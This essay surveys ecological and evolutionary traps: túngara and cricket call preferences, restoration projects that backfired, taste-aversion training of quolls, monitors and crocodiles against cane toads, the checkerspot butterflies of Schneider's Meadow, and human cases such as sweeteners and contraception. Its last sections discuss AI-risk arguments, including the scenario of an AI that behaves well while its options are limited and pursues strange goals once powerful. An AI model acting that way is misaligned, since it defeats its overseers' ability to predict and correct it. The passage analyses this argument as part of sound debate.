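History is also harder to use than the network studies may suggest, because biologists can't observe the calls and preferences of extinct frogs. They infer them from living species and the family tree that connects them, and testing one more relative can change the answer. A forecast based on this history can be no more reliable than the inference. For example, a popular hypothesis holds that male túngara frogs evolved chucks to exploit a preference that females already had. Ron (2008) questioned whether the reconstruction of ancestral preferences supports the claim that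 the preference came first.

Another approach uses data on the animals' behaviour instead of their history. *Critical Song Features for Auditory Pattern Recognition in Crickets* describes neural networks that learned from experiments in which female crickets heard artificial songs. Each network received a few measurements of a song, such as the timing of its short pulses and of the longer chirps they form, and predicted how strongly females would approach it. The researchers trained the networks on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

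This is useful for finding which features matter to crickets, but it is an easier kind of prediction. The test songs came from the same body of experiments as the training songs, so predicting the responses to them mostly means filling gaps between measured responses. A network that does this well could still mispredict the response to a song outside the tested range.

### Can people tell which calls animals prefer?

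If animals' senses work in broadly similar ways, one species' preferences should partly predict another's, even if the two share no history of using the signal. James, Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (2026), using 110 pairs of courtship sounds from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred and how strongly, with preferences ranging from 55% to 93%. In an online game, 4,196 people listened to pairs and chose the sound they liked more, giving 48,567 answers.

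Across all the pairs, people chose the animals' favourite 54.0% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. They agreed with the animals more often when the animals' preference was stronger.

The figures are low partly because people were inconsistent. When they heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. Suppose that a listener has a steady favourite in every pair but picks it with probability r. Two answers then match with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 63% when r is about 0.755. Even listeners who shared the animals' tastes exactly would therefore choose the animals' favourite only about three-quarters of the time. The last column of the table uses this to estimate how often people's steady favourites match those of the animals. The estimate is rough because it assumes that listeners are equally reliable on every pair.

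| Pairs included | People chose the animals' favourite | Estimated match between steady favourites |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.0% | 58% |
| Animals preferred one sound at least 2 to 1 | 56.4% | 63% |
| Animals preferred one sound at least 3 to 1 | 59.5% | 69% |

The evidence that agreement exceeds chance is moderate for the middle group (p = 0.02), stronger for the last group and borderline for all the pairs together. People's preferences varied a lot from one pair of sounds to the next, which limits the certainty even with so many answers.

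So human taste predicts what animals like, but only weakly. On the middle group, a person who picked the sound they found nicer would be right about 56 times in 100. Neither expert musicians nor people experienced in identifying animals by their sounds agreed with the animals detectably more than other listeners did, although people who spent more time listening to music each day agreed a little more.

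Agreement also depended on how the two sounds differed. People shared frogs' preference for lower-pitched calls and animals' preference for added trills, clicks and chucks, but showed no detectable agreement with animals about call rate. Unlike zebra finches, people preferred the songs of males that had grown up without a tutor to songs that males had learned properly. Smithsonian magazine's *Humans and Animals Often Like the Same Mating Calls* mentions geladas, a kind of monkey, as another species whose preferences people didn't share. Tamra Mendelson, a biologist who studies the evolution of beauty and had no part in the research, cautioned in a report on WLRN (2026) that in many cases humans and other animals don't like the same things.

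James and colleagues looked for a single acoustic feature that would predict the choices of both people and animals, and found none. Animals tended to prefer shorter sounds with more energy at high frequencies, while people tended to prefer lower-pitched sounds. Researchers can forecast preferences from one measurement in the case of polarized light, but this result suggests that doing so for sounds would be difficult. A courtship call varies in many ways at once, and preferences may depend on how those features combine.

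An animal's preference for an ancestral signal is not enough to show that it inherited the preference from ancestors who used the signal. Both people and Pacific field crickets preferred the crickets' ancestral chirps to the purrs that some males have recently evolved. Human ancestors did not choose mates by their chirps, so people must share the preference for some other reason, perhaps because of how ears process sound in general. The túngara networks are better evidence for the role of history because Phelps and Ryan varied the history and compared the results.

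### Restoration projects that backfired

People created some traps while trying to help wildlife or improve the land, and they presumably thought about the consequences. The trees that endangered the desert lizard in the Negev were part of a project to reclaim water and restore vegetation. To foresee the problem, the planners needed to know what attracted shrikes, the birds that used the trees as hunting perches. Even a perfect account of what the lizards liked would not have revealed the danger.

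In other projects, the planners correctly predicted what the animals would prefer but were wrong about how well they would breed as a result. Butterflies came to the restored wetland that Severns described in 2011, but few of their eggs survived there. Robertson and Blumstein describe a similar case in which restoration below dams made the riverbed more suitable for laying eggs. Salmon laid there, but the restricted flow late in the season lowered the water quality and killed more of the young. They also cite studies in which songbirds were most attracted to large nest boxes, or to places where people had put up many boxes close together, and raised fewer young there.

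These cases show the risk of forecasting only whether animals will be attracted. Restorers usually want animals to come, and many judge their success by whether they do. A trap meets that standard, so the harm can go unnoticed until someone measures survival.

These cases are weaker evidence that such traps are unforeseeable. The wetland flooded every year, and dam operators control the flow from their dams. Even without a theory of hidden preferences, planners could have asked whether the eggs or the young fish would survive the season. We also rarely know whether the planners made an explicit forecast about survival, so it may be unfair to say that their forecasts failed. Like other lists of known traps, these cases don't show how often restorers make such mistakes.

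### What a forecaster needs to know

A forecast of what mayflies will do at a new road beside a stream, made before anyone has tested it, depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows only that mayfly larvae live in water would expect females to ignore the dry road when they lay their eggs. Someone who also knows that mayflies recognise water by horizontally polarized light could measure the light reflected from the asphalt, and would then expect some of them to lay there. Expecting many mayflies to prefer the road to the stream takes knowledge of their ancestors' environment as well. Nothing in it polarized light more strongly than water, so mayflies had no reason to evolve an upper limit on the polarization that attracts them.

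The first forecaster is wrong about whether there will be a trap at all, although everything she knows is true. The second knows the cue and comes close to the right prediction. The third has reason to expect a severe trap because she knows the history. She could still be wrong, because the response may stop rising even without selection for an upper limit. The same distinction matters for whether anyone could have predicted ice cream from the fact that humans evolved to seek nourishment.

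In the first túngara study, Phelps and Ryan selected their networks only for recognising a mate's call, but they used actual calls, which gave a record of what the networks had to accept. The study is therefore less of an exception than it may look. The task description alone, "find a male of your own species", would have predicted very little about calls that no male of the species makes.

The frog's enemies are further evidence that a cue can matter more than its purpose for predicting a preference. According to Smithsonian magazine, the more complex calls that female túngara frogs prefer also attract frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies. The females are looking for mates and the bats and flies for food, yet all three favour the same sounds. Anyone who had tested which calls the females preferred could have made a fair guess about the bats. The purpose still matters for judging the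 outcome, because a mayfly lays eggs to reproduce, and eggs laid on a road instead of in water die.

For most species, biologists don't know the cues or the history in detail. Robertson and Blumstein recommend first mapping an animal's *Umwelt*, the world as its own senses present it, and then looking for ways people have changed it. They expect managers to discover many traps by symptoms that appear after the trap has taken effect, such as falling numbers, animals abandoning habitats they used to favour, or unusual movements towards buildings and lights.

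## How do animals and populations get out of a trap?

People usually notice a trap only after it has started killing animals, so it matters whether the animals can escape without help. An individual can learn from a mistake if it survives and can tell what went wrong. A population can evolve even if none of its members learns, but only if some of them already behave differently and pass the difference on to their young. When learning and evolution are both too slow, people have to change the trap or teach the animals. Robertson and Blumstein write that the relative importance of learning and evolution is unclear. Much of the evidence comes from studies of a toad in Australia and a butterfly in Nevada.

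### Why mistakes don't always teach

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that traps are often hard to learn from, even though almost all animals can learn. A trapped animal must perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then adjust its behaviour, and it stays trapped if any of these steps fails.

Fathead minnows, a small North American fish, can't see a new predator well enough in cloudy water to learn about it. Other animals perceive a cue but ignore it because it was no use to their ancestors. Some species time their breeding by day length and ignore a warm winter, which in the past did not mean an early spring.

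An animal's response can also prevent it from learning. If it avoids a good new food, it never finds out that the food is good. Some animals startle more strongly each time they hear a sudden loud noise, so they may never learn that the crack of a gun can be harmless.

Many of the worst traps give the animal no outcome it can learn from. A predator that dies from eating its first poisonous toad can't learn to avoid them. A female frog leaves after laying her eggs in a pond, so she won't know if it now dries out before the tadpoles can leave. Some animals make the choice only once in their lives. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* describes a North American butterfly that lays eggs on garlic mustard, a European plant, and sometimes prefers it. The caterpillars can't survive on the plant, but their mother is unharmed. Animals that watch each other can sometimes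 learn to avoid a toxic food without tasting it.

Even an animal that experiences the outcome may not adjust, especially if the option used to be rewarding only some of the time. If a feeding place has always had food, one empty visit is a clear sign that something has changed. But if it had food on only one visit in five, 13 visits in a row would all be empty about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³) even if nothing had changed. Psychologists call the resulting persistence the partial reinforcement effect. Plant-eating mammals that are used to plants with varying amounts of toxin may keep sampling a harmful new plant for the same reason.

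Learning can also create a trap. Cape gannets, large seabirds of southern Africa, have learned to follow fishing boats and eat the unwanted fish that crews throw overboard. A gannet perceives the boat, responds by following it, gets an easy meal and adjusts its behavior to follow boats again. But the discarded fish are poor food for its chicks. To get out of the trap, the gannet would have to learn to avoid boats even though following them gets it a meal every time.

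Whether this is strictly a trap depends on what else the gannets could eat. If fishing has left few good fish within reach, following the boats may be the sensible choice.

### Teaching predators to leave toads alone

People released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to control sugar cane pests, and the toads have been spreading across tropical Australia since. Many native predators mistake them for edible frogs. The toads' poison is very different from any found in native frogs, and a predator that bites an adult toad often dies within minutes.

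This first error is fatal, but animals learn this kind of lesson unusually fast. Many avoid a new food after it makes them sick, sometimes after a single meal. Biologists call this conditioned taste aversion. If the first toad a predator eats makes it ill without killing it, the predator may then avoid the deadly ones.

O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, tried this with northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators that had died out in several places soon after toads arrived. They gave 31 captive-bred young quolls a small dead toad laced with a drug that causes nausea, and left another 31 untrained. They put radio collars on all the quolls and released them among wild toads. Within hours, the researchers watched four untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die.

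The team estimated that 88% of trained males survived from one day to the next, compared with 58% of untrained males. For females the figures were 94% and 84%. These estimates also fall when an animal leaves the area and its fate is unknown, so they can't be used to calculate death rates. At 58% a day, only about 2% of the untrained males would have been alive after a week, yet the team recorded just 13 deaths among all 62 quolls. The researchers followed the quolls for only seven days on average, so the experiment provides good evidence that training helps at first, but little evidence about whether the benefit lasts.

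Training wild quolls is harder, because they first have to eat the bait. Indigo, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Not such silly sausages*, put out sausages made to cause an aversion to toads. About 61% of wild quolls ate a bait when they first came across one, and 40% to 68% of those then avoided further baits. So only about 24% to 41% of the quolls that found a bait learned to avoid them.

That might still be enough if the quolls needed only one lesson. In *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls?*, Webb, Legge and colleagues thought this was possible because a long-term study in Kakadu National Park had found that each generation of quolls learned to avoid toads.

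In a field trial described by Indigo (2023) in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, researchers put out baits for three quoll populations over two years and left four others untreated. After the toads arrived, the untreated populations shrank by 65% and the treated ones by 94%. Nobody knows why the treated quolls did worse. The researchers did not assign the sites at random, so the treated populations may have been in more danger to begin with, and the dose of the drug may have been too low. They also found that most quolls lost their aversion within 120 days.

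Monitor lizards have done better. In an early trial, researchers offered wild yellow-spotted monitors small live toads on a fishing pole. According to Australian Geographic's *Baby cane toads to teach goannas important lesson*, untrained lizards survived for at most 183 days, while some trained ones survived for up to 500. A larger trial covered seven areas that toads were about to reach. Scientific American reports that researchers released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of them over two wet seasons, so that the lizards would meet mildly poisonous toads before deadly ones.

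Monitor numbers fell by up to 94% at the untreated sites, while the treated populations ended the study at between 35% and 140% of their earlier size (Molloy 2024, *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*). The difference is large, although the treated site with the biggest decline still lost about two-thirds of its lizards. Once toads breed at a site, their young should teach the next generation of lizards to avoid toads. Western Australia's parks agency was still promoting the method in April 2026 (DBCA 2026, *Protecting Kimberley wildlife from the cane toad invasion*).

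Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, did something similar for freshwater crocodiles. They removed the poisonous parts from 2,395 toad carcasses, added a salt that causes nausea, and hung them up as bait. At one isolated pool, crocodiles took 96% of the toad baits on the first day and only 26% on the fifth. They still took 76% of chicken necks that day, so they had not lost their appetite.

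The effect on deaths is less certain. At Danggu, a gorge that toads had reached in 2019, rangers found 60 dead crocodiles that year and 63 the next. The team baited the gorge in September and October 2021, and rangers found only three more dead crocodiles that year. The researchers describe this as a 95% fall, but that figure compares the end of one season with the whole of another. Rangers found 12 dead crocodiles in all of 2021, and nine had died before the baiting finished, so deaths may have been falling already. But deaths stayed high at the only unbaited site, where rangers found eight dead crocodiles in each of 2021 and 2022.

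Deaths at Danggu rose again to 21 in 2022. At another gorge, which the team baited in both years, crocodiles took many baits at the start of the second year but stopped sooner than they had in the first. Some had probably forgotten what they learned in the first year and relearned it quickly.

We can't tell from these trials why the lizards did so much better than the quolls. The lizards had one obvious advantage because they learned from real toads and could keep learning without researchers present.

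Indigo also suggests that researchers in some earlier studies may have mistaken an inborn aversion for a learned one. Suppose a few quolls are born unwilling to attack toads. Months after the toads arrive, those quolls will make up a large share of the survivors, whether or not anyone trained them. The population would have started to evolve, but its avoidance of toads would look learned.

### A race against decline

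A declining population may survive by adapting before it becomes too small, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. The faster it declines, the less time it has to adapt. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 20% each generation falls below 100 in 21 generations (10,000 × 0.8²¹ ≈ 92). At that size, a bad winter or a shortage of mates can drive it extinct.

Suppose that a few of the 10,000 avoid the trap, that their young inherit the habit exactly, and that the number of avoiders grows by 10% each generation while the number of others shrinks by 20%. The table shows the size of the whole population.

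| Generation | No avoiders at the start | 10 avoiders | 100 avoiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,070 | 1,100 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 115 | 182 | 787 |
| 30 | 12 | 187 | 1,760 |
| 40 | 1 | 454 | 4,530 |

With 100 avoiders, the population never falls below about 700. With ten, it falls to about 145 and could easily die out before it recovers. A single avoider would probably not be enough, because its line dies out about 82% of the time if the number of young per avoider follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1. For the first ten generations, the three populations look almost the same, so a biologist who only counted animals would have trouble telling which would survive.

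The kind of change that set the trap also matters. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds in a landscape with two habitats. The population grows by about 7% a year in the better habitat, which the birds prefer, and by 2% in the other. In a "degradation trap", the better habitat goes bad without looking any different, and the population there declines by 17% a year. In a "novel habitat trap", the two original habitats stay the same, but people turn useless land into habitat that looks like the better one and is as bad as the degraded one.

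The chance that a bird settles in attractive habitat is

A × g / [A × g + (1 − A) × (1 − g)]

where A is the share of the available habitat that is attractive and g is the strength of the preference, with 0.5 meaning none and 1 meaning that the bird accepts nothing else. Suppose g is 0.9 and each habitat covers the same area. In the degradation trap, A is one half, so 90% of the birds settle in the ruined habitat and the population shrinks by about 15% a year. In the novel habitat trap, A is two-thirds, so 95% settle in attractive habitat, but half of those find the real thing. The population then shrinks by only about 5% a year. It takes roughly 15 years to halve, compared with four in the degradation trap, which gives it much longer to evolve.

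The full simulations, which ran for 100 years after the change, gave the same result. Degradation traps caused extinction more often, even though selection against the harmful preference was stronger in them. Part of the reason is that the landscape had lost its best habitat. When Fletcher and colleagues gave both landscapes the same average quality, degradation traps were still more dangerous, but the difference was much smaller.

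A trap gets harder to escape as a population shrinks, because crowding keeps some birds out of it. When the landscape is full, latecomers can't find room in the trap and have to settle for the less attractive habitat, which is now the better one. As numbers fall, a larger share of the birds can live in the habitat they prefer, which is the trap.

The simulated populations did better when young birds' preferences differed somewhat from their parents'. If every bird copied its parents exactly, selection soon had little variation to act on. Many trapped populations survived and kept the harmful preference because the habitat outside the trap produced enough birds to make up the losses. This may explain why biologists find trapped populations that have lasted for years. These results come from a model, though, and Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that there is little field evidence on how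 animals pass on such preferences.

### Evolved escapes

A trapped species can evolve to avoid the harmful option or to survive it, according to *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, a modelling study of insects whose young develop inside other insects.

Australian red-bellied black snakes seem to have done both. In 2006, the biologists Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that snakes from places with cane toads were less willing to eat toads, and more resistant to their poison, than snakes from toad-free places. Learning probably doesn't explain the unwillingness, because they tried and failed to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey. Repeated small doses of the poison did not make snakes more resistant either. The toads had been in Australia for fewer than 23 snake generations, which is about as long as the population in the example above takes to fall from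 10,000 to 100.

In 2004, Phillips and Shine reported another change. In two snake species that toads can easily kill, heads had become smaller relative to bodies the longer toads had been present, while two species at little risk showed no consistent change. A snake can't swallow anything wider than its gape, and bigger toads carry more poison, so a snake with a smaller head is safer even if its preference for toads hasn't changed.

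Moths may be evolving in response to lamps. Altermatt and Ebert (2016) collected young caterpillars of a small ermine moth from ten populations, some in dark places and some in places with decades of light pollution, and raised them all under the same conditions. The adults from lit places flew to a lamp less often, and because all the moths were raised alike, the difference was probably inherited. This doesn't necessarily mean they liked light less, because many insects that circle lamps seem to be trying to keep their balance. Altermatt and Ebert suspected that the moths from lit places fly less in general, which would protect them from lamps but make it harder to find food and new places to live.

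Other animals have survived but not recovered. According to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, yellow-spotted monitors persist in areas with toads but remain rare. Lace monitors, a related species, are still common at many sites that toads colonised long ago.

### The butterflies of Schneider's Meadow

Evolution can also lead a population into a trap. The best-documented case is a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow, an isolated wet meadow in Carson City, Nevada. Singer and Parmesan followed it from the early 1980s until after it died out (*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, 2018).

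The butterflies originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native annual that dries up early in the summer. A caterpillar that grew for longer became a butterfly that laid more eggs, but she laid them later, and many of her young starved when the plants withered. Cattle ranching brought in ribwort plantain, a European weed that stays green for much longer. The caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain but survived better. In 1986, for example, 80% of the egg clutches on plantain produced surviving caterpillars, compared with 29% on *Collinsia*.

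The caterpillars could use the new plant from the start, but the females' preference for it had to evolve. Caterpillars that researchers brought in from places without plantain survived on it as well as the local ones did. None of the females from those places preferred plantain, although about a fifth accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% of females preferred plantain in 1982 and about half did in 1990. Laboratory-raised offspring of the 1990 butterflies preferred plantain more than offspring of the 1983 butterflies did, although both had eaten *Collinsia*, so the change was inherited.

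In 1993, Singer, Parmesan and a colleague warned that the butterflies were coming to depend on ranching, and that people can change how they use land faster than butterflies can evolve. By 2002, the site had an estimated 1,580 caterpillar webs, and only three were on *Collinsia*. In 2005 and 2007, every female the researchers tested preferred plantain.

The owner died, the meadow changed hands in late 2005 and the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantain, and by March 2007 it surrounded 96% of the plants. The butterflies need warmth, and researchers later found that the spots where they would lay eggs were 13.4°C warmer than the air on exposed plantain but only 6.0°C warmer on plants in the grass. The researchers searched in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 and found no eggs, caterpillars or adults.

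*Collinsia* was still growing in the dry scrub at the edge of the meadow, where the grass hardly spread. Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if it had kept using both plants. But by the time the cattle were gone, the variation in preference that could have saved it had apparently been lost. The butterflies also had almost no time to change back. They have one generation a year and disappeared within about three years of the cattle leaving, whereas the preference for plantain had taken eight generations to rise from 7% to about half.

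The evidence that the grass killed the butterflies is circumstantial, because there was no comparison meadow where the cattle stayed. But the explanation fits what happened to other butterflies that need warm ground. Britain's large blue died out after a disease killed many of the rabbits that kept its grassland short, and conservationists could bring it back only after restoring grazing.

Plantain may also have delayed the butterfly population's extinction by 20 years. In January 1988, a record frost without snow cover reduced the population to a small sheltered area that happened to have no *Collinsia*, leaving plantain as the host that could sustain it.

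Singer and Parmesan say that the case doesn't fit the published definitions of a trap, because plantain was the better plant when the butterflies came to prefer it. *A poison'd chalice tale*, a first-hand account of the research, calls it an "eco-evolutionary trap". The last two years of the case look like an ordinary severe trap. Unusually, though, the preference had evolved by natural selection within the researchers' own careers, and each step had been adaptive at the time.

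The grass thinned out by itself in 2008. In 2014, the researchers went back to confirm the extinction but found nine caterpillar webs, all on *Collinsia*. The nearest known population was 37.7 km away, and a related subspecies had spread only 4.5 km in ten years. A wildfire in 2012 had made *Collinsia* near that population grow bigger and last longer. The butterflies there then multiplied, and some may have reached the meadow as a result. The newcomers are much like the original population before it took to plantain, so the cycle could start again.

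Taylor's checkerspot, a related and critically endangered butterfly, may be in similar trouble. Severns and Guzman-Martinez (2021), in *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions*, report that it came to depend on the same plantain more than a century ago. A plant disease from Europe now kills the leaves in winter, when the caterpillars are feeding. The only native plant that could feed them then, *Collinsia*, is rare where they live. But checkerspots can use plantain without becoming dependent on it. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* describes a checkerspot population that does well on plantain but still lays eggs on its ancestral plants, where its caterpillars can still grow.

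### Changing the trap

When animals can neither learn nor evolve in time, people can change the trap. This works even if every animal keeps its harmful preference, but someone has to notice the harm and find its cause. Robertson and Blumstein describe four options: making the trap less attractive, making it less harmful, keeping animals away from it, or making the alternatives more attractive.

The white grid on solar panels is the clearest measured success in making a trap less attractive. Smoother beer bottles may have had a similar effect on jewel beetles. The largest effort is Florida's campaign against beach lighting. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted the state's recommendations, and the local power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights.

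Robertson and Blumstein report that these and other conservation efforts led to a 100-fold increase in green turtle nests. Hatchlings saved by the lighting campaign can't explain much of that increase. The campaign began in the early 2000s and green turtles take decades to mature, so few of those hatchlings can have nested in the following decade. Darker beaches may have attracted more adult females, which avoid lit beaches, but that is a separate effect. The campaign depends on local rules with loopholes and on property owners who are hard to persuade.

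Banning fishing to help African penguins is an example of making a trap less harmful. Young penguins swim to areas of cold water rich in plankton, which used to mean plenty of sardines and anchovies, but overfishing has removed most of the fish. South Africa's penguin population has declined by 5.6% a year since 1978. Experimental bans on fishing improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised the population's growth rate by as much as one percentage point a year. At best, the population would halve in about 15 years instead of 12. The experiment tested the remedy only indirectly, because it measured the benefit to chicks, while the trap catches young birds that have already left the colony.

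Some endangered bark beetles lay their eggs in piles of logs, and sawmills then kill the young. Moving the logs to central stores, away from the beetles, would keep the adults from laying eggs in them. Victorsson and Jonsell estimated in 2013 that this would increase the beetles' reproductive success by 5% to 23%. It would work without any change in the beetles and without anyone knowing what attracts them to cut logs.

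One option is to make the alternatives more attractive. Robertson and Blumstein give the example of lamps at the base of a bridge that keep insects near the water, though they don't say how many more eggs survive as a result. This option requires the most knowledge, since whoever installs the lamps must know what attracts the insects and where their eggs will hatch. It also leaves the road as dangerous as before, so the insects are safe only while the lamps stay on.

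## What happened when human preferences met modern options?

Unlike the animals that encountered roads, lamps and plantain, people invent most of their own new options and can find out what those options do to them. Writers on AI also cite humans more often than any other species, usually with junk food, artificial sweeteners or contraception as the example. Robertson and Hutto's criteria of preference and fitness apply to these cases too.

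### Sugar, sweeteners and contraception

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the human sweet tooth as a simple rule to eat sweet food immediately. When food was scarce, sweetness signaled energy-rich food, such as ripe fruit, and anyone who waited might lose it. Companies now mass-produce unhealthy sweet food, which Yong and colleagues link to metabolic and cardiovascular disease.

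The harm to health is clear, but the loss of fitness is harder to show, because much of the disease comes after people have had their children. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, point out that any claim of mismatch needs a "currency", usually fitness, in which the organism does worse. They mention the geneticist James Neel, who argued in the 1950s that modern amounts of fat and salt do reduce reproductive fitness.

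The preference for sugar may not explain all of the harm. Neel later attributed the rise of type 2 diabetes to genes that had adapted to an ancestral diet. A rival hypothesis attributes it to poor nutrition in the womb, which prepares the body for food scarcity that never comes. If the rival hypothesis is right, two people who like sugar equally and eat the same food could have very different risks of diabetes.

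Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, appeals to the same liking for sweetness but provides no energy. A hungry forager who ate it instead of honey would be in a severe trap. Most people who use it today have more energy than they need, and they choose it because it lacks the calories that sweetness used to signal. Randomised trials generally find that people who replace sugar with sweeteners lose a little weight. Observational studies link sweeteners with weight gain and diabetes, but people who are already gaining weight may be more likely to choose them.

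Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without pregnancy. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that people have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms, and that their brains don't check whether sex could produce a child before making it pleasurable.

Modern contraception's effect on the number of children people have is hard to isolate. Fertility in developed countries has fallen below the level needed to replace the population, and Yong and colleagues note that several developing regions are following. But French families began to shrink in the late 18th century, long before the pill, so modern contraception can't be the only cause. Some couples also use it to delay or space births and have as many children as they would have had without it.

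| Case | Cue or drive | New option | Effect on health | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar and fat | Taste that marked energy-rich food | Cheap, concentrated food | Harmful in excess | Probably negative, hard to measure |
| Sweeteners | Sweet taste | Sweetness without energy | Slight weight loss in trials, long-term effect disputed | Unknown |
| Contraception | Desire for sex | Sex without conception | Mostly beneficial, since it prevents risky pregnancies | Fewer births, but other causes contribute |

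Contraception is probably the best candidate for a trap if judged only by its effect on fitness, but people who use it are not making a mistake in the ordinary sense. A couple who use condoms know exactly what they are preventing, whereas a mayfly that treats a road as a pond gets no signal that the road lacks what ponds gave its ancestors.

### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, use these cases in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming, because selection could far more easily produce an urge to hoard than a brain that plans for winter. Likewise, our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes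 rather than for nutrition. The supplement argues that these tastes now lead us away from good nutrition, and that eating only the tastiest foods would make it harder to find a mate and have children.

In the book's next example, aliens who have watched our ancestors evolve try to predict what we will eat. They might know that our bodies run on fat and sugar and that we need salt. They could then predict a taste for raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, which fits those facts at least as well as ice cream does, but they would not predict ice cream. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains in its summary of the argument, sucralose looks even harder to foresee because it provides none of the energy that made a taste for sweetness useful.

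Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who know how they trained an AI still can't tell what it would pursue once it had far more power. The economist Robin Hanson (2025, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*) takes them to mean that we can infer little from a mind's history about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*) object that human learning within a lifetime is a better model of AI training than evolution. But Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about people, which we can examine separately.

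In *And it was surprisingly good* (Liu, 2025), Alice Liu describes serving the aliens' recipe, bear fat with honey and salt flakes, to about ten fellow writers. She used rendered fat rather than raw because she was worried about parasites. Six of the writers rated the snack and ice cream out of ten in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally, and both foods averaged 8.5.

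This is weak evidence about people in general, because the tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and compared a fancy novelty with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that some of his admirers may have been determined to prove him wrong, and that the snack isn't a popular treat in supermarkets. Still, nobody rated it below seven, so the aliens would have been right about these six people if they had predicted only that people would enjoy the dish when they came across it.

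Supermarket sales depend on more than taste. Bears are an expensive source of fat because they are dangerous, breed slowly and eat some meat, while cows eat grass and can be milked without being killed. Commenters on Liu's post also pointed out that pure fat is hard to digest in large amounts, whereas the fat in cream is already dispersed in water. Aliens who had studied farming and digestion could have worked out some of this. But another commenter noted that such reasons are much easier to find when you already know the answer is ice cream.

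One commenter saw a further problem. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that seems well behaved while its options are limited and then does something strange when it can have whatever it wants. But if people really preferred bear fat with honey and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, they would move towards what the aliens had predicted as they became more powerful. The commenter still didn't think the aliens' prediction would hold, because people who could design any food would probably choose something stranger than either dish.

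The sucralose example depends on what the aliens know. As the book describes them, they resemble the forecaster who knew that mayfly larvae live in water but not how their mothers find it. Aliens who also knew that the tongue detects sweet molecules, not energy, could have predicted that people would like any molecule that activated the same receptors. They still couldn't have predicted whether chemists would find a safe one, or that so many people would want to eat fewer calories.

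| Outcome | Does it follow from the known cue? | What else would an observer need to know? |
|---|---|---|
| People like concentrated sugar and fat | Mostly | Where the liking levels off |
| People like sweet things that contain no energy | Yes, if the observer knows how taste works | Whether such substances exist |
| People buy sucralose | No | That many people have too much to eat and want to be thinner |
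| Ice cream outsells bear fat with honey | No | Farming, digestion, refrigeration and custom |

Even in the first row, sweeter is not always better. One of Liu's commenters finds frosting so sweet that it is almost painful to eat, so for some people the reaction norm for sweetness starts to fall before it reaches the most concentrated foods.

The argument therefore holds for particular products but not for the general direction of human tastes. How much this matters depends on what one needs to predict. Someone could have foreseen most of the damage to health without thinking of ice cream, by predicting only that people would eat too much sugar and fat once these became cheap. That forecast would not have helped anyone predict which animals people would farm.

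### Have people stopped doing what they evolved to do?

People who argue from contraception usually reason that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, that humans use contraception to avoid having children, and that an AI that people optimise for some goal may therefore not pursue that goal either. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, the researcher Kaj Sotala disputes the first two steps.

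He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. At the start, 60% of the copies of the colour gene are the light version and the rest are dark. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore 45 and 32.5, and the light version's share rises to 67.5%. These fitnesses measure how strongly the breeding favoured light moths, but the breeder wanted the moths themselves, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness.

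The trait that selection favours also changes in nature. Peppered moths in England were mostly light, then mostly dark where soot blackened the cities, then light again when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that we should expect people to pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as sex, status and looking after children, rather than fitness itself.

A commenter called leogao replied that a breeder can choose any colour, but moths in the wild changed colour because a different colour now helped them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore come closer than any colour to being what selection optimises. This seems right, but it doesn't affect Sotala's practical advice. Knowing a person's drives helps more in predicting what they will do than knowing that those drives once raised fitness.

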